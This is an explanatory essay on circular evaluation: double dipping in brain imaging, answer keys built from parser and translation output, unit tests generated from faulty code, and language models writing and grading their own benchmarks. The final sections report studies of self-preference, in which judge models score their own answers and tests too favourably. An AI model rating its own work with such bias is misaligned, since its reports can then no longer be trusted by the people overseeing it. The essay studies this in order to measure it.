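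His main example is a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for machines that learn autonomously. The proposal criticises current AI systems because human experts have to manage their learning. It suggests judging new systems by how many attempts they need to learn a task, compared with people, and by how many hours of speech they need to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that these measures record only how quickly performance improves, so a system could do well on them without learning in the self-directed way the proposal calls for.

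For the summaries, this account describes something that might happen later. The team gets the 94% on the first afternoon, when it still thinks a good summary is one that informs the reader, and a reader quiz would expose the problem at once. A year later, new colleagues may have learned what a good summary is from the checklist, and editors may find a clear paragraph without bullet points unprofessional. The team would then see no reason to run the quiz, and might reject its results if someone else did.

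Even then, people's beliefs about the target have probably changed, rather than the target itself. Readers of a misleading summary are still misinformed, whatever the editors think of its format. Kalaitzidis's own criticism depends on a similar point. He holds that the ability a benchmark claims to measure remains out of reach while people stop noticing its absence, which is possible only if the ability differs from what the test detects. His argument is stronger for concepts such as "reasoning" or "autonomous learning", where researchers disagree about what counts as the real thing and a popular test may settle the matter by default. But his evidence is a close reading of one proposal, and he doesn't trace how the meaning of any such concept changed over time.

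The regressional reading therefore explains the high score better, since it accounts for all 44 points without assuming that anyone's goals have changed. Kalaitzidis explains why such a score might go unchallenged for years. Whether to call the regressional effect Goodhart's law is mostly a matter of definition, though the name can affect when people look for problems. Those who associate the law with pressure on a target will look after a metric has come into use, but this metric was already uninformative when the team wrote it.

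### Finding effects in random numbers

Brain researchers have studied this mistake more thoroughly than most, because their methods make it easy to commit. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically about 100,000, and most papers analyse only a few in detail. Researchers often pick the voxels that seem to respond to whatever they are studying and then measure how strongly those voxels respond. Using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it is called *double dipping*. The chosen voxels correspond to the team's ten features, and the measured response to its 94%.

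Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the effect with scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task the participants judged whether each object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain, revealed which category of object a person was seeing and which task they were doing. They proceeded in four steps:

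1. Using all the data, they kept every voxel in the region whose activity differed between any two conditions at a significance level of 0.001.
2. They divided the data into odd-numbered and even-numbered scanning runs.
3. From the odd runs, they computed the average pattern of activity for each condition.
4. They matched each pattern from the even runs to whichever of two patterns from the odd runs it resembled more.

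This method was right more than 90% of the time for both the category and the task, compared with 50% for guessing. Kriegeskorte and colleagues then replaced the scans with random numbers, which contained no information about either, and got equivalent results.

Step 1 had already used both halves of the data, even though steps 3 and 4 used them separately. It favoured voxels that, by chance, behaved consistently across the odd and even runs, and step 4 then measured this same consistency. When the researchers chose voxels without looking at the test data, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the task on the real scans. Accuracy for the category on the real scans fell to about 75% but remained significant. The circular analysis had given similar scores to a real effect, to an effect for which the sound analysis found no evidence, and to pure noise.

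Stricter statistics do not always prevent this, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed by simulating a case where the selection was sound. They placed an active region of 100 voxels in an artificial brain and made it respond equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They then searched for voxels that responded more to A than to D, properly correcting for the number of voxels searched. The search found the right region, but noise affected which voxels at its edge were included, and those that happened to be high during A were more likely to get in. When the researchers compared A with B inside the region, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the roughly 5 expected from a correct test. At the stricter 0.01 level, they found one in 9 simulations instead of about 1.

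This distortion is much smaller than the one in the experiment with random numbers, and is probably closer to the typical case in published work. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results". It makes data look more consistent with the hypothesis, and so makes papers more attractive to authors, reviewers and editors. It can therefore arise and spread without anyone intending to cheat.

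### How common it was, and how much it mattered

Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008 to find out how often researchers made this mistake. They found that 57 of the papers (42%) had at least one selective analysis that wasn't independent of the selection. Another 20 (about 14%) gave too little detail to tell.

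A paper counted towards the 42% if it had at least one circular analysis, even if its main conclusion rested on something else, so the figure is not the share of papers that were wrong. Kriegeskorte and colleagues asked whether all these studies were incorrect in their main claims and answered, "We do not think so." They could not tell how large the distortions were without reanalysing the data.

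The survey appeared during a heated argument about brain imaging. *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, later compared the answers of five researchers with differing views to 14 questions. They agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors less so. Thomas Nichols thought that circularity produced very few false positives but often exaggerated the size of real effects, and noted that the exaggeration shrinks towards zero as the true effect gets larger. Edward Vul guessed that between a third and a half of fMRI papers contained some slight distortion. He considered circular estimates meaningless because nobody can tell how inflated they are without redoing the analysis. The five did not agree on whether papers should include such estimates, but they agreed that any included need an explicit warning.

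The same discussion contains a close parallel to the two shares of inflation. The five researchers agreed that what makes two sets of data independent depends on the claim. New scans of the same people are enough to support a claim about those people, but a claim about people in general needs new people, because a second scan of the same person repeats whatever is peculiar to that person's brain. Likewise, new summaries from system A support claims only about A's habits.

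Studies using *electroencephalography* (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, show how much this can matter. Researchers often cut each person's recording into pieces a few seconds long and assign the pieces at random to a training set and a test set. A model can then do well on the test by recognising people it has already seen. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) compared this random split with one that kept all of a person's pieces together. They used one set of recordings from 49 patients with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 people with memory complaints but no diagnosed impairment, and another from 14 patients with epilepsy. In both sets, the random split strongly overestimated how well a model would do on new people. Most of the 63 published studies they surveyed had used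 the random split.

*Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026) measured the difference with recordings from 121 children. Conventional methods lost more than 24 percentage points of accuracy when tested on children who were not in the training data. In these studies the circularity comes from a trained model instead of a list of criteria, but the 24 points resemble the system-specific share because both remain when the test uses new data from the same source.

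*Feeding the machine* (Cwiek, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 250 studies that applied machine learning to fMRI scans of people at rest. Some of the studies kept part of their data unused until the final test. Accuracy on this part was on average about 13% lower than accuracy from cross-validation alone. Cross-validation repeatedly sets aside a different portion of the data for testing and trains on the rest. It should in principle prevent double dipping, but researchers may look at the results, adjust their model and run it again, and each round lets the test data influence the model a little more.

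Nobody seems to have repeated the 2008 count in the same form, so it is unclear whether double dipping has become rarer. *Double dipping revisited* (Button, 2019) concluded that after ten years the practice had not disappeared. Splitting the data is the simplest protection, but scans are expensive, and the average fMRI study in 2015 had only 19 participants, too few to split and still detect an effect. Button adds that even separate data don't help if researchers choose their selection rule after seeing an interesting result. Researchers can prevent this by registering their plan in advance, but few did. Between 2013 and early 2019, they published about 26,000 fMRI articles but registered only 102 fMRI studies on the Open Science Framework, a public registry.

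More specialised reviews continued to find the problem. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of 86 imaging studies of people who had lost language abilities after a stroke, identifies ten that chose brain regions circularly. Eight of these defined the region using one group and then compared that group with another, which gives the first group an advantage much like A's over B. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* identifies at least three studies that chose their measurements using the whole sample, including the part meant for testing, and several more that left this unclear. It also notes that the highest accuracies often came from studies that selected measurements in some way.

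The highest later estimate is for a different kind of circularity, in which researchers compare a new idea with a rival so weak that the new idea almost always wins. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, examined studies of the brain as a network and judged that 56% contained at least one such analysis. By a rough extrapolation, this would amount to more than 3,000 studies in a decade. In his worked example, an invented network property has a value of 3.02. This looks like a discovery when compared with random networks that lack the brain's known clusters, which have a typical value of 2.72, but not when compared with random networks that include them, which have a typical value of 3.00. The 56% can't be compared with the 42%, because an analysis can be circular in Rubinov's sense without using any data twice. Both kinds of analysis have a likelihood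 ratio close to 1, since the test result would have supported the idea whether or not it was true.

Surveys like these count suspect analyses but don't show how many conclusions would change. Finding that out requires redoing the analyses, as a laboratory in Liverpool did with ten years of its own EEG experiments. The laboratory had been studying a brain response to symmetrical patterns and had often chosen which electrodes to analyse after looking at the data. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues, 2022) recalculated everything with three fixed sets of electrodes. The basic response held up well. Between 169 and 177 of the 249 measurements were significant with each fixed set and with the original choices.

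Finer comparisons, such as whether one kind of symmetry produced a stronger response than another, were less robust. With the original electrodes, 38 of 40 such effects were significant, compared with 35, 33 and 29 with the fixed sets. Makin and colleagues concluded that their flexibility had increased the number of significant effects but had barely changed their main findings. That agrees with Nichols's point about effect sizes, because choosing electrodes afterwards made little difference to large effects but could determine whether a small one was significant.

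## What happens when the answer key is made from the system's own output?

In the imaging studies, researchers used the data to choose which measurements to analyse. In language technology and software testing, a system's outputs more often enter the metric through the answer key, because people often save time by building the key from a machine's answers.

### Correcting a parser's work

A *parser* is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The parsers in the experiment below label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, link it to the word it depends on, and name the relation between the two. In "you need help", for example, "help" is a noun that depends on "need" as its object. A parser that mistakes "help" for a verb will probably get the relation wrong too.

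The Penn Treebank team, who built a large collection of analysed English text, reported in 1993 that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels was faster than labelling from scratch and gave better and more consistent results. Projects for German, French, Arabic and many other languages later used the same method. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested whether the resulting answer keys are fair.

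They took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and recruited five MIT students, who trained for two months and then analysed such sentences for five more. For each sentence, Berzak and colleagues assigned four of the students at random to make three answer keys:

- For the human key, one student analysed the sentence from scratch and a second corrected the analysis.
- For the Turbo key, a third student corrected the output of a parser called Turbo.
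- For the RBG key, a fourth student corrected the output of a parser called RBG.

Each key was therefore a first attempt that students had corrected once, without knowing whether it came from a person or a program. The table shows each parser's score on each key, which is the percentage of words it linked to the right word with the right relation.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
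| Human | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers tied on the human key, but each beat the other on the key made from its own output. Someone who had only the Turbo key would conclude that Turbo was 4.3 points better than RBG and made about 11 mistakes per 100 words, though it made nearly 18 on the human key.

Berzak and colleagues attribute this to *anchoring*, people's tendency to keep their judgements close to a value they have already seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an uninformative starting number can shift people's estimates. A student who would have chosen one analysis of a difficult word may accept a different one that is already on the page. Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of this, because the students had to delete a marker beside each word to approve it, which made words harder to skip. They also had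 far more practice than most people who do this work.

Each parser also scored higher on the other parser's key than on the human one. On average, a parser gained 6.35 points when scored on its own key instead of the human one. It would have gained 2.47 of those points on its rival's key too, so only the other 3.88 gave it an advantage over the rival. Comparing the two parsers on either parser's key therefore misses the 2.47 points, much as the checklist looked nearly fair when the rival system had learned from A's summaries. Testing on fresh sentences would also not help if students made the new key the same way, so this inflation belongs to the system-specific share.

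The shared gain could mean that the students let through mistakes that both parsers made, or that the parsers were right, or at least defensible, where the human key differed. To find out, Berzak and colleagues asked the fifth student to rank the competing answers wherever the keys disagreed, without knowing their sources. For the relation between words, these judges preferred the human key to Turbo's in 61.5% of disagreements and to RBG's in 57.7%.

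The preference was much stronger where a student had approved an answer that only one of the parsers had given, with the judges choosing the human key's relation about 80% of the time. Where both parsers had given the approved answer, the judges chose the human key's relation only 51.6% of the time, about even, but they still moderately favoured the human key, at 58.5%, when judging which word another word depends on. Much of the 3.88-point advantage therefore seems to come from mistakes that the students failed to correct, while much of the shared gain may come from sentences with two acceptable analyses or from slips in the human key. The judges had trained with the other students and may have shared their conventions, but that cannot easily explain why they objected so much more to answers from a single parser.

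To build a key with less effort, Berzak and colleagues propose that people review the answers on which several parsers agree and work from scratch on the rest. They did not test the proposal, and it would still leave any mistakes that all the parsers share.

Anchoring also weakens one of the usual checks on an answer key, which is how often two people agree. In the 1993 study, people who labelled words from scratch agreed 92.8% of the time, and people who corrected a program's labels agreed 96.5%. Two people also agree when they both leave the same mistake uncorrected, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that the labels are better.

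### Grading a new translator against an old one

Translation companies use the same shortcut. A system drafts a translation and a person corrects it, which is called *post-editing*. The corrected text can later serve as a *reference*, the translator's term for an answer key. When a company replaces its system, it often keeps the old post-edits because new ones would be too expensive to commission each time.

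*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an older translation system's output remains after people correct it. It used 24,220 short English texts, each with a Hindi draft by the older system, a person's corrected version of that draft, and a newer model's translation. It compared the Hindi versions by *edit rate*, roughly the number of word changes needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length. The average edit rate was 0.43 between the corrected version and the old draft, and 0.52 between the corrected version and the new translation. The corrected version was closer to the old draft in 55% of cases and closer to the new translation in 24%, with ties in the rest.

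This is weaker evidence of anchoring than the parsing experiment, because nobody translated the same texts from scratch. A Hindi translator who had never seen the old draft might also have preferred its rather formal vocabulary. But Dhaipule and colleagues kept only post-edits in which the editor had modernised the style or tidied the punctuation, so ordinary post-edits may be even closer to the draft.

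They then trained the new model in several ways, one of which was simply to imitate the post-edits. Their own method, StalePO, makes both the old draft and its post-edit less likely, the draft more so, while keeping the model close to its original translations. The table compares the results on 5,000 test pieces. *BLEU* measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference, here the post-edit, so higher is better. Edit rate is shown as a percentage, and lower is better. The quality column shows the change in the share of translations that passed all seven of a judge model's checks, which cover such things as accuracy, fluency and the company's style rules. The judge's input did not include the post-edits.

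| Training | BLEU | Edit rate | Change in quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 51.6 | 0 |
| Imitating the post-edits | 45.8 | 50.2 | +1.8 |
| StalePO without its word-by-word constraint | 41.0 | 56.8 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | 36.4 | 53.5 | +14.9 |

Imitating the post-edits gave the best BLEU and edit rate but hardly improved quality. StalePO improved quality the most but had the lowest BLEU. Professional translators who checked 2,000 pieces confirmed the improvement, measuring it at 13.8 points. A company that chose its training method by BLEU would have picked imitation over StalePO.

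The ranking is not perfectly reversed, since the method with the second-largest improvement also had the second-highest BLEU. Some of the damage the metrics registered from StalePO was also real. The share of translations that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the judge model and by 3.5 according to the translators, because the new model sometimes simplified too much or left words untranslated. The overall improvement came from style and fluency. The conflict also comes partly from a change in what the company wants. Its style guide now asks for everyday borrowings such as a Hindi spelling of "enter", while the post-edits often have the formal Hindi word, so an old answer key can preserve the company's earlier goals as well as the previous system's habits.

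### When the key is worse than the systems

People can avoid anchoring by translating from scratch, but their references may still share features with machine translations. Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, trained a model to rewrite machine translations as more natural text. On one test set of news stories translated from English into German, the rewriting cut BLEU from 38.2 to 32.2, but human raters judged the rewritten versions slightly more fluent (4.59 out of 5, compared with 4.49) and slightly more accurate.

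Human translators had written these references without using any system's output. But translators also tend to follow the wording of the original, which gives their text a recognisable style called "translationese". A machine translation in the same style matches the reference better than a natural sentence does. Researchers later tried to reduce this bias by having people paraphrase the references.

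In 2019, people could at least assume that the human reference was the better translation. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) checked this assumption against the records of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems in which experts mark the errors in each entry, including the human reference. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, none ranked first in any of the three pairs. The human reference came second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth of 19.

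The experts found errors in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. These percentages alone are weak evidence about whether the machines are better, since the 2022 English-to-Chinese reference ranked first despite having errors in 86% of its segments.

Once systems are better than the reference, a metric based on agreement with it can count an improvement as a mistake. If the reference gets a date wrong, a system loses points for getting it right. Kim and colleagues looked for this effect in the 2024 English-to-German data by treating one human reference as a translation and scoring it against the other. They used only the 288 segments where the first reference had no marked errors. On chrF, a metric that counts shared sequences of characters, these translations averaged 59.9 when the other reference also had no marked errors and 52.2 when it contained an error.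 Some of the drop probably reflects harder sentences, because a metric that doesn't use the reference also gave lower scores to the second group.

In a larger test, Kim and colleagues deliberately damaged the references but left the machine translations unchanged, which should lower the scores if the metrics work well. When they swapped a small share of the names in a reference for others, scores from two of the best current metrics, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, rose in 38% and 30% of segments. The researchers also report that chrF rose in 98% of segments across all levels of name-swapping, by 43 points on average. That is hard to explain if only the names changed, since a wrong name should reduce the number of characters the reference shares with the translation. A language model produced the altered references, and it may have changed more than the names.

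An obvious response to poor reference translations is to have people correct the best system's output. The resulting key might contain fewer mistakes than a translator's own work, but it would make the comparison less fair by favouring the system that wrote the first draft. The keys in the parsing experiment did not have this advantage in accuracy, because the parsers were worse than the students.

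### Tests written from the code

In software, a *unit test* runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, which serves as the answer key. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but the programmer wrote "more than £50", so the program charges £4 for delivery on an order of exactly £50. A good test would have an expected charge of £0 for that order, so it would fail and reveal the mistake. If someone instead creates the test by running the program and recording the result, the expected charge will be £4 and the test will pass.

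Testers call the source of the expected result an *oracle*, and the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one the *oracle problem*. A computer can generate inputs quickly, but it can't easily determine what the program should do with them. Traditional test generators avoid the problem by treating the code as correct. *EvoSuite* (Fraser and Arcuri, 2011) introduced a tool of the same name for Java programs. The tool searches for a set of tests that exercises as much of the code as possible, then adds expected results that "concisely summarize the current behavior".

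Language models seemed able to avoid this problem, because they can read names and comments and might guess what a program is for. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested this on 24 Java projects. They showed four models some code and an expected result, and asked whether the result was correct. The expected result was correct in both conditions, but in one of them they had inserted a fault into the code. A model that judged by the program's purpose would give the same answer in both.

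All four models recognised correct results less often when the code was faulty. When given the whole class, DeepSeek V3 recognised 55% of correct results if the code was correct and 39% if it was faulty. GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% to 47%, and Codestral, a model specialised in programming, fell from 81% to 72%. Part of this drop may come from a general tendency to reject results rather than from reliance on the code, because the models also rejected more of the incorrect results when the code was faulty.

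The same experiment indicates that models infer a program's purpose partly from the names in its tests. When the researchers replaced the descriptive names in human-written tests with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. A name like "shouldThrowForExistingPath" records what the programmer intended, even if the code does something else.

These models were classifying other people's expected results. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examined what happens when models write the tests themselves. Five newer models solved programming exercises, and the study kept solutions with a fault that was fairly hard to find, meaning at least half of the exercise's own tests missed it. The models then wrote tests under several conditions. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed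 on a correct one.

Tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation where it had produced the faulty code, and 25% when it started a new conversation with only the exercise description. All five models did better without the code.

When models were given both the description and the code, fault detection was on average 13.2 points lower than with the description alone, and only 1.9 points higher than with the code alone. Once the code was available, the models seem to have largely ignored the description. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote 7,789 tests when told to check its work, but these detected fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than a full description with the code.

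One comparison suggests that the expected results caused the problem. A test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program and the correct one give different results on its input, whatever result the test expects. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, yet they detected the most. Tests written with the code in view often used an input that triggered the fault but expected the wrong answer, like the £4 test. The tests ran a similar share of the code in most conditions, usually above 95%, so this popular measure of test quality would not have revealed the problem.

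Whether the model sees the incorrect code seems to matter much more than how incorrect the code is. In one experiment in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), the similarity score between the faulty code and a correct version rose from 0.38 to 0.75, but the share of faults detected rose only from 58.8% to 61.2%.

Unlike a short exercise, a real project can keep a bad test for years. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied 145 past changes to three widely used Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas). They inserted small faults into the changed code and kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty code and the original, correct code,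 which gives four possible outcomes.

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 8–17% |
| Fails | Passes | 2–5% |
| Passes | Passes | 41–70% |
| Fails | Fails | 16–37% |

The tests in the first row are *fault-enforcing*, because they count the faulty behavior as correct. In each project they outnumbered the tests that revealed a fault by at least 3.5 to one. In one SciPy example, the fault made a function raise an error with its ordinary settings, and the generated test expected that error.

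The usual procedure for generating tests makes this outcome almost certain. A tool runs each new test on the existing code and revises or discards it if it fails. A test that reveals a fault in that code fails by definition, so the tool removes the tests that a developer most needs to see. The 2–5% in the second row exist only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that still failed after six rounds of revision.

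They then followed the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 further changes to each project. At the end, between 83% and 91% still passed with their fault present. In nearly all the other cases, someone had rewritten the faulty part of the code. The projects' own tests caught 36% of the faults in SciPy at some point, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

These figures show that the tests rarely became correct as the surrounding code changed. They don't measure how long real mistakes survive, because the faults were artificial and the researchers reinserted them into each later version, so no developer had a chance to notice and fix them. Charoosaei and colleagues also used a single, fairly small model. A stronger one might more often detect that the code is wrong, but a tool that discards failing tests could still discard the test that exposes the error.

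### Tests written from the requirements

The alternative is to write tests from a statement of what the program should do. Ma and Eistv (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with ten real bugs from a Java library. They described the intended behaviour of each function in ordinary language, and five models, without seeing the original code, wrote a program to give the expected results. Ma and Eistv compared those results with their own reading of the requirement and with what the library did.

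Four of the five models agreed more often with the requirement than with the library. The best, DeepSeek-V3, matched the requirement in 88.9% of cases and the library in 85.9%. The differences are small partly because the library matched the requirement in about 96% of cases. It is also unsurprising that most models agreed more with the requirement, since they were given only the requirement.

Answers from a separate source can still be wrong. All five models did poorly on a rule that depended on counting the digits of a number, though they all handled a time-zone rule perfectly. Mistakes made independently of the code do less harm than copied ones, because they usually make a test fail and the developer will look into it, while a copied mistake makes the test pass. The main drawback of independent tests is the time people spend on false alarms.

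Ten bugs from one library are too few to show how well the method works in general. Ma and Eistv also wrote the requirements after reading how developers had fixed each bug, so their descriptions may have been unusually clear about the point that had gone wrong. In practice, a requirement may not mention the case. The shop's promise of free delivery on "orders of £50 or more" settles what happens at exactly £50, but "free delivery over £50" would leave the programmer and the tester to guess about that case.

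### What a regression test is for

Fraser and Arcuri wanted EvoSuite's expected results to help developers notice when the code's behaviour changes. They never claimed that the results show whether the code is right. A test with this purpose is called a *regression test*. It guards against a *regression*, a change that breaks something that used to work.

Suppose a programmer rewrites the shop's delivery code to make it faster and wants every customer to pay the same as before. A suitable test records the old code's charge for each of a hundred orders and fails if the new code changes any of them. The old code is the correct standard here because the programmer wants to know whether the new code does the same thing. A pass is strong evidence that it does, but hardly any evidence that the charges were right in the first place.

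Even the mistaken £4 test is useful, because it alerts someone if the charge on a £50 order suddenly disappears, which may mean the shop's accounts no longer match its receipts. The test will also fail when a programmer corrects the rule on purpose, and the right response then is to change the test. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that this takes work, because the programmer has to find out whether the code or the test is wrong. A newcomer who finds the failing test among hundreds of others may assume that it reflects the shop's policy and undo the correction.

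The case for copying a program's current output into its answer key is strongest when the code has been in use for years, because customers and staff have had time to complain about its worst mistakes, and other programs may depend on its oddities. New code has no such record. Charoosaei and colleagues generated their tests when a change enters the project. At that point developers want to know whether the code is right, but its current behaviour is the least reliable guide.

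## What happens when a model writes or grades its own test?

A language model can now write the questions for an evaluation, supply the answer key and mark the answers, including its own. When it writes the test, it may choose questions it answers well or put its own mistakes into the key, much as the £4 delivery charge got into the shop's test. When it marks the test, it may score its own answers, or those of closely related models, too highly. Researchers call this *self-preference*, and it can occur even when people wrote the questions.

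### When the judge's own answers really are better

Suppose a judge model gives its own summaries an average of 8 out of 10 and a rival's summaries an average of 6. The gap may come from self-preference, but the judge's summaries may also be better. Many early studies measured only the gap. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that such a study would classify a model as narcissistic even if it correctly preferred its own answers to those of a much weaker rival every time.

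Researchers need another judgment of the same answers to separate the two explanations. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" as a stand-in for real quality and subtracts them from the judge's scores for its own answers. If the gold judgment of the judge's summaries is also 8, there is no sign of bias, but if it is 7, the judge has overrated them by a point. The judge may overrate all summaries, so it helps to check whether it also scores other models' summaries a point too high.

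*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) calls self-preference *legitimate* when the judge's own answer is objectively better and *harmful* when it is objectively worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate, and models that did well at a task also judged it more accurately. But harmful self-preference persisted, particularly on questions the judge had answered badly. When stronger models were wrong, they showed more of it, but they were wrong less often.

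A model with a stronger bias toward its own answers can do less damage overall if it is wrong less often. Suppose a rival's answer is always correct. A strong model gets 10% of the questions wrong, and in those cases it picks its own wrong answer 60% of the time. A weak model gets 50% wrong and picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time. Self-preference then makes 6% of the strong model's verdicts wrong and 20% of the weak model's. A model's preference for its own answers may often be justified on average because those answers are better, but that doesn't help a team catch the wrong ones, which it most needs to catch.

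### Three models that each ranked themselves first

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied models both writing and grading tests of machine translation. They used three leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and translated between English and four languages with relatively little training text: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Model-written tests are most tempting for such languages because human-made ones are scarce.

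In the main experiment, one model wrote 200 texts in a language such as Bemba, following instructions that specified each text's topic, length and style to keep the texts varied. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them scored every translation from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues then used the scores to rank the models on each text and averaged each model's ranks. The table shows the results for the four directions into English, where a lower rank is better. The averages are all below 2 because the models often tied.

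| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others.

Xu and colleagues define a model's self-bias as its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests, so a negative value means the model ranks better on its own test. Claude's self-bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. The same calculation gives −0.26 for Gemini and −0.29 for GPT.

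This definition uses the other models' judgments as a substitute for true quality, a weakness because those models favour themselves too. A perfectly fair model would get a negative number if the other models pushed it down on their own tests. The results are therefore good evidence of self-favouring among the three models, but weaker evidence of which does it most.

To separate writing the test from grading it, Xu and colleagues had each model write the texts but used MetricX-QE, an automatic translation metric unrelated to the three models, to score the translations. They also had each model score translations of texts that people had written.

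| The model's job | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Scoring the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Scoring produced more bias than writing for all three models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, since the models were more biased when they did both jobs than when they only wrote. But only Claude's figures look like one bias added to another. Gemini and GPT showed less bias when they did both jobs than when they only scored, though the researchers caution against comparing those two rows directly because the human texts differed from the model-written ones.

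It is less obvious why writing the texts helps a model when an outside metric does the scoring. A model asked for a text and its translation together may avoid whatever it can't translate. The scores suggest this happens, but the bias remained when the models wrote only the texts. Xu and colleagues attribute the rest of the bias to the few patterns each model falls back on in a language it knows poorly, which it then handles better than other models do.

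Heavy repetition appeared in 22% of Gemini's texts. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats the same word dozens of times, and Gemini translated the whole stretch as "various other activities". When the models translated Gemini's repetitive Bemba texts, the repetition remained in 81% of Gemini's translations, 87% of GPT's and 95% of Claude's, so Gemini gained a small advantage from the defect in its own texts.

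If this explanation is right, the bias should shrink in languages the models know well, and it mostly did. Claude's self-bias was −0.62 from Bemba into English but +0.14 from English into Bemba, where it wrote the texts in English. Gemini showed no self-bias on Kurdish, which Xu and colleagues think may be because Kurdish is better represented in training data than the other three languages. They also had the models write and mark general questions for chatbots, and Gemini's self-bias was −0.39 in Bemba but only −0.02 in English. GPT was an exception, with a self-bias of about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba, so poor command of the language can't fully explain the bias.

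More varied texts reduced self-bias somewhat. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 that most resembled the model's other texts with the 50 that least resembled them. When MetricX-QE did the scoring, the less similar set reduced self-bias from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT, and removed it for Claude. When the model also did the scoring, Claude's self-bias fell only from −0.69 to −0.60 and GPT's hardly changed, which makes sense because varying the texts doesn't make the judge fairer.

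### When the model also writes the answer key

The translation tests had no answer key. In *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote questions with answers in mathematics and general language understanding. The study judged the results against respected human-made tests, which avoids relying on biased judgments from competing models.

Tests differ in difficulty, so Yuan and colleagues first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human-made test. Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests, and a model gets 75% on its own test and 69% on the human-made one. Its ratios are 1.25 and 1.15, so its self-bias is 0.10. Yuan and colleagues found an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

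They then changed one part of the test at a time to see where the bias came from.

| What the model supplied | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer key accounted for most of the bias. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key is likely to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the test then counts the mistake as correct. Similarly, the students who corrected parser output left some of the parser's mistakes in their keys, but here nobody looks for the mistakes. The three biases add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. For the choice of questions, another model, o3-mini, reworded and answered the questions, though humans should have done this.

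Wording mattered little here, but each model's habits of phrasing seem to have mattered a lot in the translation study. These results are compatible because Yuan and colleagues tested the models on subjects and in a language the models know well, and Xu and colleagues also found few such habits under those conditions.

A human-made test is also an imperfect baseline for measuring self-bias. Some models did relatively worse on nearly every model-written test than on the human-made one, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to leaked questions. Those models' training data probably included the human-made test, which raised their scores on it and made their self-bias look smaller than it was.

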